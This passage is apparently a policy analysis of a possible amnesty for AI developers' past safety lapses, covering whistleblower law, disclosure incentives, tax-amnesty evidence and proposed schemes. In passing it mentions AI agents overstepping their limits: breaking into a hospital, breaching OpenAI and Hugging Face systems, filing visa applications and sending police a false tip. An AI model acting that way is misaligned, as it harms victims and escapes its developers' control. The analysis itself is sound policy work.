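### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company for life. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2m at stake. After the press reported the terms in May, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements.

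The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged employees from contacting regulators.

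The dispute influenced later legislation. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making contracts that stop certain employees from reporting to the authorities. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, gives restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for a federal law.

### When an employee reports before the company

Suppose the engineer tells the developer about a possible crime on 1 March and tells the Justice Department on 10 March. Before August 2024, the developer could no longer have earned the department's main benefit for reporting itself, according to Covington (2024). The department then created an exception for companies that report within 120 days of the employee's internal report (here, by 29 June).

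The current rule, from March 2026, is stricter. Beveridge & Diamond's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* explains that the company must report "as soon as reasonably practicable" and within 120 days, even if it has not finished investigating. Prosecutors could therefore reject a report on day 100 if they thought the company could have made it sooner, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down and Commits to Departmentwide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. A developer that confirmed the intrusion in mid-March and waited until June would be taking that risk.

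The exception applies only if the engineer reports internally. If the engineer goes only to the department, the company does not get the 120-day period to make its own disclosure. Companies therefore benefit from having an internal channel that employees trust.

An AI amnesty could let a company disclose a failure even after an employee has reported it, but a seven-day deadline for warning victims should still apply.

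### Who AI law protects

California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. That now includes violations of SB 53, such as a developer breaking its published safety framework. SB 53 adds protection for reports of lawful but dangerous conduct, but only for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

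It is unclear how many employees SB 53 protects. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could cover only part of the safety team. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often rely on them to test models.

The danger must also meet SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk, whereas New York's general whistleblower law can cover serious harm to one person.

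Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send the reporting employee monthly updates and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), give officers and directors quarterly summaries. This makes it harder for executives to later deny knowing about a problem. But an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who made an honest but poorly supported report could lose their anonymity and then have no legal claim if the developer retaliated.

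In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It applies to unlawful conduct and to conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, so it would generally not cover a danger that the AI Act does not address. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have gone further and promised not to punish people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. Kodama and Chen note that employees can send reports to the AI Office through an online tool.

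A U.S. federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover more conduct than either law. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it has been before a Senate committee since. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had not finished the defense bill by early December, and both proposals will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

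| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who it protects | Does lawful but dangerous conduct count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | In force | Employees | No |
| SB 53's additional protection | In force | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| EU whistleblower directive | Applies to the AI Act since August | Employees, contractors and some relatives | Only if it defeats the purpose of a rule |
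| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill in committee | Employees | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Defense-bill amendment | Proposed | Employees and contractors | Yes, on the same test |

These laws fit past failures badly. Under SB 53's danger test, a developer's activities must "pose" a danger, and an intrusion that ended last autumn may no longer pose one. The engineer in the hospital case would probably have to argue that the developer broke a law, perhaps by violating its safety framework or making a false statement about its tests. An amnesty statute could remove this doubt by protecting anyone who reports a lapse the amnesty covers, whether or not the lapse was illegal.

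### Reports to people outside government

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not mention journalists, independent evaluators or safety groups.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been in contact with outside groups. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

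OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the safety group Redwood Research. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared and why that justified firing them.

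Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute have both exposed AI companies' safety incidents. Nolan (2026) therefore goes too far in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* by concluding that these companies alone decide what the public learns about their incidents. That conclusion is much closer to the truth for failures confined to a company's own machines.

The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of its newest models months before the Hugging Face breach. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's answer to an earlier congressional letter did not mention these warnings. An authority deciding whether a company had disclosed everything would want to hear from those employees directly. An amnesty should therefore protect staff who speak to the authority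 or to the evaluator checking the company's account, and let them speak without a manager present.

### An insider who shares the blame

Suppose the engineer who knows most about the hospital intrusion is the one who skipped the check on the test machines. Protection from retaliation would not stop a prosecutor from charging that engineer, and might not stop the developer from firing them for the mistake itself.

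Antitrust law offers a model. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has had a Leniency Policy for Individuals since 1994 (White & Case, 2026). A person who took part in a cartel can avoid criminal charges by reporting it before the division hears about it from anyone else. The other conditions resemble those for companies; for example, a cartel's leader cannot qualify.

This would also give a developer that acted alone a reason to disclose quickly, because executives would have to consider that the engineer may apply first and get protection without the company. The engineer should keep that protection even if the company later fails the disclosure test, because otherwise it would depend on the honesty of the people the engineer had reported.

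The antitrust policy covers only criminal charges, but an AI engineer is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over confidential information. An AI scheme would have to limit those as well. It should also exclude a manager who understood the danger and overruled the people who warned about it, because that manager resembles a cartel's leader more than its other members.

### Paying and protecting the insider after a company confesses

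A reward for reporting could tempt the engineer to go straight to the authority before the company has a chance to fix the problem. The SEC reduces this temptation. If an employee reports internally and then contacts the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats the date of the internal report as the date of the employee's report to the SEC. It also credits the employee with what the company discloses as a result of the internal report, so the company cannot take away the reward by confessing first.

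A reward scheme needs to consider safety staff separately because finding problems is their job. The Justice Department's pilot generally excludes senior, compliance and audit officials from rewards. ACC Docket describes an exception that can apply 120 days after the official reported the problem internally. An AI scheme could treat safety researchers the same way, which would give the company time to act on their reports without letting it ignore them.

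If the engineer could have received 10 to 30 percent of the $10m fine, waiving it in full would cost them between $1m and $3m. Under the Justice Department's policy, a company that escapes prosecution must still give up its profits from the offence, which can leave money for a reward, but the developer made no profit from the hospital intrusion. An AI scheme could instead base the reward on the waived fine and require the developer to pay it. The developer would still save at least $7m.

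A company's confession to an intrusion can also expose the insider who reported it. A full account has to state who knew and when, and if it names only ten people, the developer might guess which of them spoke to the authority. The authority could accept anonymous reports through a lawyer, as the SEC does, and keep employees' names out of any version given to victims or the public.

The developer would still know who was on the list, so the penalty for retaliation has to be large enough to deter it. California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, although an employee can also sue for damages. An amnesty authority could impose a much larger penalty by cancelling the waiver if the developer punished anyone for reporting. In the hospital case, that would cost the developer $10m.

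## Whether amnesty encourages future carelessness

Amnesty cannot cause failures that have already happened, but it can make future ones more likely if developers come to expect another amnesty. They would then have less to lose from their next lapse, so they may spend less on preventing it. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when one expects to be spared the consequences. Motta and Polo use the same reasoning when they warn that leniency can make cartels cheaper.

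### A second amnesty in numbers

Suppose an authority holds an amnesty this year and says it will be the only one. Next year, the developer in the hospital case has to decide whether to spend $14m isolating its new test machines. If it doesn't, an agent will break into another hospital. As before, the intrusion would have a 0.2 chance of costing the developer $100m, an expected penalty of $20m, so the developer pays for the isolation.

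Now suppose it thinks a second amnesty might open before anyone discovers the intrusion, and that confessing would then cost only $5m. If the chance of a second amnesty is a, the expected penalty is

(1 − a) × $20m + a × $5m = $20m − a × $15m.

| Chance of a second amnesty | Expected penalty | Does the developer isolate its machines? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20m | Yes |
| 0.2 | $17m | Yes |
| 0.4 | $14m | Either choice costs the same |
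| 0.6 | $11m | No |
| 1 | $5m | No |

The charge for confessing matters as much as the chance of another amnesty. If confessing under a second amnesty cost $18m, in line with Kaplow and Shavell's rule, even a developer certain of that amnesty would spend $14m on isolation, and would still confess if a lapse happened anyway. Any charge between $14m and $20m would have both effects.

### Amnesty as insurance

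That calculation assumes the detection probability never changes. In practice, a developer can wait and see whether it rises. Suppose the detection probability has a three-in-four chance of being 0.1 and a one-in-four chance of jumping to 0.5 because someone invents a better way to search old logs. The average is still 0.2, so without an amnesty the developer still isolates its machines.

Under a permanent amnesty that charges $18m, the developer would confess if the risk were high and stay silent if it were low, when silence has an expected cost of $10m. Its expected penalty falls to 0.75 × $10m + 0.25 × $18m, or $12m, so it no longer pays for isolation. The authority would have to charge more than $26m to restore the incentive to take care. The developer would still confess at a charge just above $26m if the risk jumped, because silence would then cost it $50m.

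*Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) models taxpayers who decide whether to hide money abroad before they know how likely they are to be caught, and who differ in how much evasion troubles their conscience. The least scrupulous evade and never confess, while the most scrupulous always pay. A middle group evades, then confesses only if the risk of being caught rises. A cheap way to confess draws people who would otherwise have paid into this group, so evasion increases.

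In the model, a government should still offer disclosure if catching evaders is expensive, because doing so raises revenue after administrative costs. Langenmayr surveyed German tax offices and estimated that a case of foreign-account evasion cost them about €2,600 to process after a confession and €22,400 without one. This part of the argument applies poorly to AI, because a tax authority that collects an old debt with interest has recovered most of its loss, whereas nobody can undo an intrusion into a hospital. A safety authority would have to weigh any extra lapses against what it saved on investigations.

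Laboratory evidence supports the insurance effect. *Tax amnesties and the insurance effect* (Müller, 2024) reports that participants in a tax game who could anticipate an amnesty complied about 9 to 10 percent less.

### The US offshore programme

In 2009, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offered partial amnesty to people who disclosed secret foreign accounts. They had to pay the tax they owed, interest and a penalty that included 20 percent of the account's value. The ordinary civil penalty could reach half the account, and evaders also risked prison. About 15,000 people took part, and the median participant paid roughly $16,000 in tax and interest and $108,000 in penalties. By October 2015, the IRS's offshore programmes had brought in $8bn, according to an agency release cited in the World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015).

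Langenmayr tested whether the programme also encouraged evasion, using US residents' deposits in offshore banking centres such as the Cayman Islands and Singapore. The comparison was a weighted mix of Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Sweden, chosen to match US deposits before 2009. After the programme began, US deposits fell much less than deposits from the comparison countries. When Langenmayr repeated the comparison for countries that had introduced no such programme, the gaps were smaller.

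The result fits the model, but the measure is crude. The deposits include companies' money, and some of the fall in the comparison group in 2010 may reflect the euro crisis. The figures also leave out Switzerland, which held 42 percent of the accounts declared in 2009. The US was pressing Swiss banks, and someone who moved a secret account from Zurich to Singapore would have looked like a new evader. The study is therefore better evidence that disclosure programmes can encourage evasion than of how much they encourage it.

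### Single and repeated amnesties

Studies of total tax collections have found little lasting harm from amnesties. Alm and Beck (1993), in *Tax Amnesties and Compliance in the Long Run*, concluded from Colorado's 1985 amnesty that a typical amnesty was unlikely to raise much new revenue or damage compliance. Torgler and Schaltegger (2004), in *Tax Amnesty and Political Participation*, note that Colorado also stepped up enforcement afterwards, which may have hidden some damage. *Tax amnesties and income tax compliance*, a study of Spain's 1991 amnesty, found no short- or long-term effect on collections.

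Total tax collections are a crude measure, however. Torgler and Schaltegger cite a review of 43 US state amnesties that raised between 0.008 and 2.6 percent of a state's tax revenue. If the people who used these amnesties became somewhat less honest, total collections would barely change.

*An Examination of Firms' Responses to Tax Forgiveness* (Shevlin, Thornock and Williams, 2016) compared individual companies based in states that held amnesties with similar companies elsewhere, using state tax as a percentage of profit. This rate fell by 0.64 percentage points after a first amnesty, 0.69 after a second and 1.25 after a third or later one. Small listed companies accounted for most of the change. The average amnesty raised about $100m and led these companies to pay an estimated $28m less in later years.

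This is the best evidence that repetition makes matters worse, though it has weaknesses. The tax rate covers every state where a company operates, and it can fall because of legal tax planning. States also tend to hold amnesties when they are short of money, so an economic downturn could affect both the amnesty and the companies' taxes. By contrast, Sanchez Villalba (2017), in *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties*, found that frequent amnesties in the Argentine province of Tucumán brought payments forward without changing long-run revenue.

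Switzerland has had a permanent tax amnesty since 2010, which waives all fines once per person. Baselgia (2023) counts 155,658 participants by 2020 in *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information*. They declared at least 66.4bn Swiss francs of hidden assets, and nearly 70 percent of them came forward because foreign banks were about to start reporting their accounts. In the canton of Bern, participants' declared wealth rose by more than half on average and stayed at the higher level. Participants therefore did not go back to hiding their wealth, but foreign banks were now reporting many of their accounts. The study does not test whether other people evaded more because they knew they could confess later.

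### Careful developers and public anger

Leonard and Zeckhauser warn in *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy* that an amnesty may anger honest taxpayers. A careful AI developer would have a similar complaint. If it spent $14m on isolation, while a careless rival spent nothing, caused an intrusion and paid $5m under the amnesty after confessing, the rival would be $9m ahead.

The best reply is that concealment already rewards carelessness, since four times out of five the rival would have kept the whole $14m by concealing its failure. If the amnesty made the rival repay the $14m and pay the $5m charge, it would end up $5m worse off than the careful developer, not counting any gain from releasing a model sooner.

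The public may also see an amnesty as impunity. Torgler and Schaltegger ran tax experiments with 122 people in Switzerland and Costa Rica, some of whom could vote on an amnesty. The voters generally rejected it, even after discussing it, but those who had discussed it before voting paid more tax afterwards. The experiments were small, but they suggest that an open debate in a legislature would be better than a private deal with a regulator. Compensation for victims would probably help too, as it did in Gibson's South African survey. Defenders of an amnesty can also point out that it would often replace silence rather than punishment, since most of the known lapses of 2026 have led to no penalty.

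### Gaming the application

Companies might confess trivial failures to earn goodwill, much as users of the EPA's policy mostly disclosed paperwork violations. They would gain little if the waiver covered only the lapse they described. A developer that confessed to 12 harmless test failures would still face the full penalty for the hospital intrusion. The authority should also not treat earlier applications as evidence of good character. Trivial confessions would still take up its time, so it would need to set a minimum level of seriousness for applications, such as the federal definition of a control near miss.

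A more serious abuse is for a developer to apply for amnesty after learning that a newspaper is about to publish the story. Langenmayr's German figures show how strongly people respond to this kind of news. In February 2010, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid an informant €2.5m for data on Swiss bank accounts. Germans made 28,329 voluntary disclosures that year, about 18,100 more than the average for the previous four years.

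These late confessions were still worth having, since they brought in an estimated €690m. Similarly, a confession on Tuesday could give the hospital three days' warning before the article appeared. That might justify a reduced waiver, but not a full one. An AI authority could tell late applicants from early ones by requiring all applicants to list every press enquiry, employee complaint and subpoena they had received about the lapse, and could cancel the waiver of any applicant that left one out.

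### A regulator that needs its applicants

An authority can come to depend on the companies it forgives. Amnesties look cheap for what they bring in. Shevlin and colleagues describe a 2010 tax amnesty in Pennsylvania that cost $12.6m to run and collected $254m. An AI authority would be tempted by evidence rather than money, because confessions would reveal failures it lacked the staff to find. With only a few frontier developers to regulate, it might approve a weak application to avoid discouraging the next one.

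Besides separating the coordinator from the authority that grants amnesty, the legislature could fund a minimum number of inspections regardless of how many companies confessed. The authority could also publish how many lapses it had found without a confession. If that number fell to zero, developers would know that staying silent had become safer, but the legislators who set the budget would know it too.

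### Safeguards with evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for a fixed cutoff date. A company that sees a tax amnesty coming can stop paying, use the money as a free loan, and settle the debt during the amnesty. *Strategic Tax Planning for State Tax Amnesties* (Ross and Buckwalter, 2013) examines US state revenue in the months before amnesties held between 1982 and 2011. States that excluded recent debts from their amnesties collected more in those months than states that included them. The paper's main estimate is that deliberate delay accounted for 4.3 to 6.4 percent of what an average amnesty recovered. A second method, which tries to correct for how states chose their rules, gives an estimate of 12.9 to 16.5 percent.

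The cutoff has to come before people can foresee the amnesty. Delaware's 2009 tax amnesty, for example, was part of the governor's 2008 election platform. A cutoff for AI lapses should therefore fall no later than the day a government first proposes the scheme. However, developers would then get no leniency for accidents between the proposal and the opening of the amnesty, so they might keep those lapses hidden. Delaying a tax payment is a simpler decision than neglecting test machines, so the effect on safety could be smaller or larger than the effect on tax payment.

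Laboratory studies support tougher enforcement after an amnesty. In *Amazing Grace*, Alm, McKee and Beck (1990) found that participants complied more when an amnesty came with tougher enforcement than when enforcement became tougher without one. Average compliance fell after an amnesty, according to Torgler and Schaltegger's account of the experiment. In an Indonesian experiment, Kurniawan and Juanda similarly found that strict audits and penalties after an amnesty raised compliance, while expecting another amnesty lowered it (*Kajian Kebijakan Pengampunan Pajak dengan Pendekatan Eksperimental*).

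In the two-period example, a developer that puts the chance of a second amnesty at 0.6 skips the isolation. The developer would pay for it again if the government raised the total loss on discovery from $100m to more than $137.5m, or raised the detection probability to more than 0.275. But the government would have to follow through, and Ross and Buckwalter cite research showing that US states have gradually stopped pairing amnesties with tougher enforcement.

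There is only indirect evidence for limiting the amnesty to a single application window. Shevlin and colleagues' results suggest that repeated amnesties do more damage, so a single amnesty should do less. But a law that opens one window cannot stop a later government from opening another.

### Safeguards that rest mainly on argument

The argument for making companies repay what they saved is strong. In the two-period example, a developer that had to repay $14m plus a $5m charge would gain nothing from carelessness, even if it were certain of another amnesty. If the detection probability could jump, that $19m would be too little, and the total would have to exceed $26m. Tax amnesties in the US and Switzerland show that people will still confess when they have to pay back taxes with interest, at least when they fear exposure. They do not show that repayment makes anyone more careful. A higher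 charge can also discourage companies from disclosing serious cases, as the EPA's experience suggests.

Excluding reckless conduct from the amnesty is the most direct way to address moral hazard. A developer that skips isolation because it is counting on an amnesty has made a deliberate choice, so it would not qualify. The rule works less well when carelessness consists of many small decisions, such as hiring fewer people to read logs or taking longer to fix a known fault, because no single document would prove that the developer was relying on the amnesty. The EPA and the FAA both have such exclusions, but the studies of their programmes do not separately measure how the exclusions affect care.

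In *Tax Amnesties, Recidivism, and the Need for Reform*, Alm and Soled (2021) propose barring anyone who has used a tax amnesty from later ones for the same tax in the same jurisdiction. Switzerland has a milder rule. People who disclose a second time pay a penalty of at least 20 percent of the tax, according to Langenmayr's survey of national rules, while those who are caught usually pay 100 percent, according to Baselgia. High participation in Switzerland shows that such a limit need not deter people from disclosing, but it can't show that the limit prevented evasion, because everyone faced the same rule.

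A complete bar on repeat amnesty would work badly for AI. Anthropic disclosed separate groups of failures in July, September and October 2026. If the first disclosure had used up its only amnesty, the company would have had no legal reward for the next two. A smaller penalty discount for each later disclosure would preserve some incentive to confess. The limit should also follow the business when it changes hands or moves into a new subsidiary. Otherwise, a developer could regain its first-time discount by reorganising.

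### Whether developers would believe in a last chance

Governments often repeat amnesties they described as final. In Shevlin and colleagues' sample, 30 of the 39 US states that offered companies an income tax amnesty later offered another. Ross and Buckwalter point out that policymakers struggle to make credible promises about what their successors will do. In Alm and colleagues' 1990 experiment, participants who had been through one amnesty expected another, even though the experimenters had told them there would be none.

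The IRS followed its 2009 programme with another in 2011 and, in 2012, one with no closing date. It raised the penalty each time, from 20 percent of the account's value to 25 and then 27.5 percent, so people who had waited for better terms paid a higher rate.

Gil, Holz and colleagues (2023), in *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*, tested a "last chance" message in the Dominican Republic, which opened an amnesty in 2020 after earlier ones in 2001, 2007 and 2012. The tax authority randomly divided about 125,000 debtors into five groups. Of those who received no message, 18.3 percent joined the amnesty. The last-chance message raised that share by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a simple reminder. Among the largest employers, the last-chance message raised participation by about five points compared with no message. Only a warning about prison significantly increased the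 average payment, by about 25 percent.

Large companies may therefore take a final offer more seriously than most people do, which is encouraging for an AI amnesty. But a company could join an amnesty and still be careless afterwards. The researchers found no fall in later income tax payments, though their estimates were imprecise. Everyone in the experiment could join the amnesty, so the experiment tested the effect of the messages rather than the amnesty itself.

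A government's promise never to repeat an AI amnesty would be especially hard to believe. Someone drafting a scheme in June 2026 would probably not have thought of models filing visa applications or sending police a false homicide tip, and new developers will appear after any amnesty window closes. Each new kind of failure would give the government the same reason for an amnesty it had the first time, and developers know this.

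A government may find it easier to promise that later terms will be worse. It could offer generous terms once, for lapses before the cutoff date, and publish a permanent, much higher charge for confessing later ones. In the example with a changing detection probability, a charge of $30m would make isolation worthwhile even for a developer that knew it could always confess. The developer would still confess if the probability jumped to 0.5, but at 0.1 it would stay silent, so the authority would learn about fewer new lapses. The arrangement also depends on the cutoff date not moving. South Africa extended its cutoff by five months, and an AI developer that expected a similar extension could treat the generous terms as insurance for its next test.

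## Proposed and attempted schemes for AI developers

No government has offered AI developers a conditional amnesty for past safety lapses, and no published proposal clearly includes one. The closest proposals would encourage early incident reporting, protect outside auditors, or shield developers that publish safety documents. In November 2026 a White House task force recommended leniency for companies that report cyber incidents, but the better accounts suggest that the leniency was meant for victims of attacks.

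### Protection for developers that report

The GovAI brief that called for mandatory reporting of near misses also recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting. Its other recommendations would limit what a developer could gain from a safe harbor. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents, and the government would check that the developer had fixed the failure.

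A pilot would have to define "early". In the hospital case, a report in April would come about six months after the intrusion but only a month after the developer discovered it. Counting from discovery, as the EPA does, would give the developer a reason to come forward.

An older proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect developers from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This protection may be much narrower than an amnesty. For example, it could stop a business partner from suing because a report revealed confidential information, but still let a hospital sue over an intrusion that the report disclosed.

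Under the same proposal, developers joining a voluntary scheme would make a payment beforehand and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Suppose a developer deposits $20m and gets $4m back each year. If the authority discovers a concealed intrusion after two years, it can keep the remaining $12m. That is much more than California's maximum penalty of $1m per violation, although a developer with something to hide might not join.

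### Protection for auditors and researchers

Two other proposals use the term "safe harbor" for protecting outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends safe harbors for third-party evaluators, along with whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm from AI products already in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends protecting good-faith safety research and auditing if the auditors follow established best practices. It also warns against creating a liability gap, in which injured people would have nobody to sue.

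Neither proposal includes an amnesty for developers. But protecting auditors would make concealment riskier and an amnesty more attractive, because an auditor with access to the transcripts might find the hospital intrusion.

Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. No auditor today could therefore certify that a developer had disclosed everything important, so an authority would need the power to withdraw an amnesty if new evidence appeared.

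### Immunity in exchange for published documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from some civil lawsuits over mistakes their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits, and a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

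Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1bn of property damage. A developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports, and would lose the protection if it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in spring 2026, while Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a transparency law should not free developers from accountability.

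Neither bill would lead the developer to disclose the hospital intrusion. The RISE Act covers professionals' use of a product, but the intrusion happened during the developer's own test. The Illinois bill covers only much larger incidents. A developer could also publish every required document without mentioning any particular failure.

Broad immunity would weaken other safeguards too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a government evaluator would test models before release but could not block them. The paper treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for the developer's other obligations. Immunity would also give developers little reason to buy liability insurance, so no insurer would inspect their safeguards or charge them more for weak ones.

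### From threats to leniency at the White House

In September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of leading AI companies. He called it "morally binding". He also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

The task force took its first action in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that it told developers to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their models. The task force called this a national security obligation, but *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. The following week, the task force's leaders warned that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will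 not be tolerated".

On 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to Stan (2026), members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, took charge of building a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents.

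At this stage the policy gave developers little reason to disclose failures, because the task force offered nothing in return. Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the FTC, which was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer's lawyer would want to know whether the FTC could use a report to the task force in a case against the developer.

The task force met again on 12 November. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

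Accounts differ on what the task force then recommended. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, claims that the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The newsletter also mentions at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report in good faith, but describes it as relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. The newsletter's version fits the Reuters account better and comes from a stronger source. Emergent's post also gives the wrong date for the meeting.

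In the hospital case, the hospital could therefore hope for leniency if it reported the stolen passwords, but the developer whose model stole them would have no clear promise of it. In practice, it could be hard to separate developers from affected companies. OpenAI's agents breached OpenAI's own systems before they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI might argue that it was an affected company too.

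Even if the recommendation covered developers, it would be a weak amnesty. Each agency would decide whether to follow it, and "flexibility" could mean anything from a smaller fine to a later deadline. State authorities, the European Commission and private plaintiffs could ignore it. It is also unclear whether a company could report an old incident and still qualify.

On 3 December, the administration met six companies that had signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's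 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries Reuters' report of the meeting, does not mention relief from liability.

These auditors may find old lapses, so developers could face a higher risk of discovery in 2027 before any authority has told them what they would gain by confessing.

| Proposal | What someone must disclose or do | What they get | Who would decide | Does it clearly cover past lapses? |
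|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's pilots | Report incidents early and candidly | A safe harbor, on terms for governments to set | Governments running the pilots | No |
| *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* | Take part in a reporting framework | Protection from liability for taking part | Legislators or regulators | No |
| Brundage and colleagues | Audit or research in good faith, following best practices | Protection for the auditor or researcher | Policymakers and developers | No |
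| Bommasani and colleagues | Evaluate a developer's models from outside | Protection for the evaluator | Policymakers | No |
| RISE Act | Publish a model card and specification | Immunity from some lawsuits over professional use | Courts | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety and transparency reports | Immunity for very large disasters | Courts | No |
| White House task force's recommendation | Report cyber incidents and vulnerabilities | At least 12 months of regulatory flexibility | Each federal agency | Unclear |

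### A scheme for past lapses

A scheme for past lapses would have to combine rules from several fields. Each clause of the hypothetical US scheme below has a precedent and a serious alternative.

1. Congress creates the scheme by statute, as South Africa's parliament did, so that it can bind federal agencies, the states and private plaintiffs. It could add the scheme to a successor to the FRONTIER Act, which, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it, already combines incident reporting with independent audits and preemption. A joint agreement between agencies would be quicker, but it could not limit victims' claims.

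2. The scheme covers control incidents and control near misses, as the federal guidance of October 2026 defines them, even if no law required a report. It excludes a company that knew about the particular danger, or deliberately avoided learning about it, and went ahead without reasonable precautions. This adapts the aviation rule on inadvertent violations. The EPA's exclusion of serious harm would be easier to apply, but would keep out the failures that victims most need to hear about.

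3. Only lapses from before the day the government first proposed the scheme qualify. US states that excluded recent debts from tax amnesties lost less revenue to deliberate delay. A cutoff on opening day would bring in more lapses, but would reward carelessness in the months before it.

4. Applications stay open for 12 months and then close, as South Africa's did. A developer can reserve its place with a marker, borrowed from cartel leniency, and then has 90 days to search its records and submit a full account. The EPA's offer never closes, which suits lapses that take years to find but lets a company wait until discovery looks likely.

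5. Developers that disclosed a lapse before the scheme opened can apply on the same terms. South Africa similarly accepted applications from people whom courts had already convicted. Leaving these developers out would be cheaper, since the authority already has their confessions. But it would give a company that hid an intrusion better terms than Anthropic, which published its own, and would teach developers to wait for the next amnesty.

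6. The applicant discloses every serious lapse in a defined set of test runs. For each one, it names the model and the test, explains who knew what and when, and lists any deleted logs. It also explains how it searched, and lists every press enquiry, employee complaint and subpoena it has received about the lapses. South Africa let applicants confess one incident and stay silent about others. That rule would probably attract more applicants, but would let them choose their least embarrassing failures.

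7. A neutral coordinator modelled on CERT/CC warns victims within seven days. It sends the technical cause to other developers by day 45 and publishes the company's name and account by day 90. Confidential reporting, as at NASA, would cost applicants less business, but only a near miss that affected no outsider could stay confidential safely.

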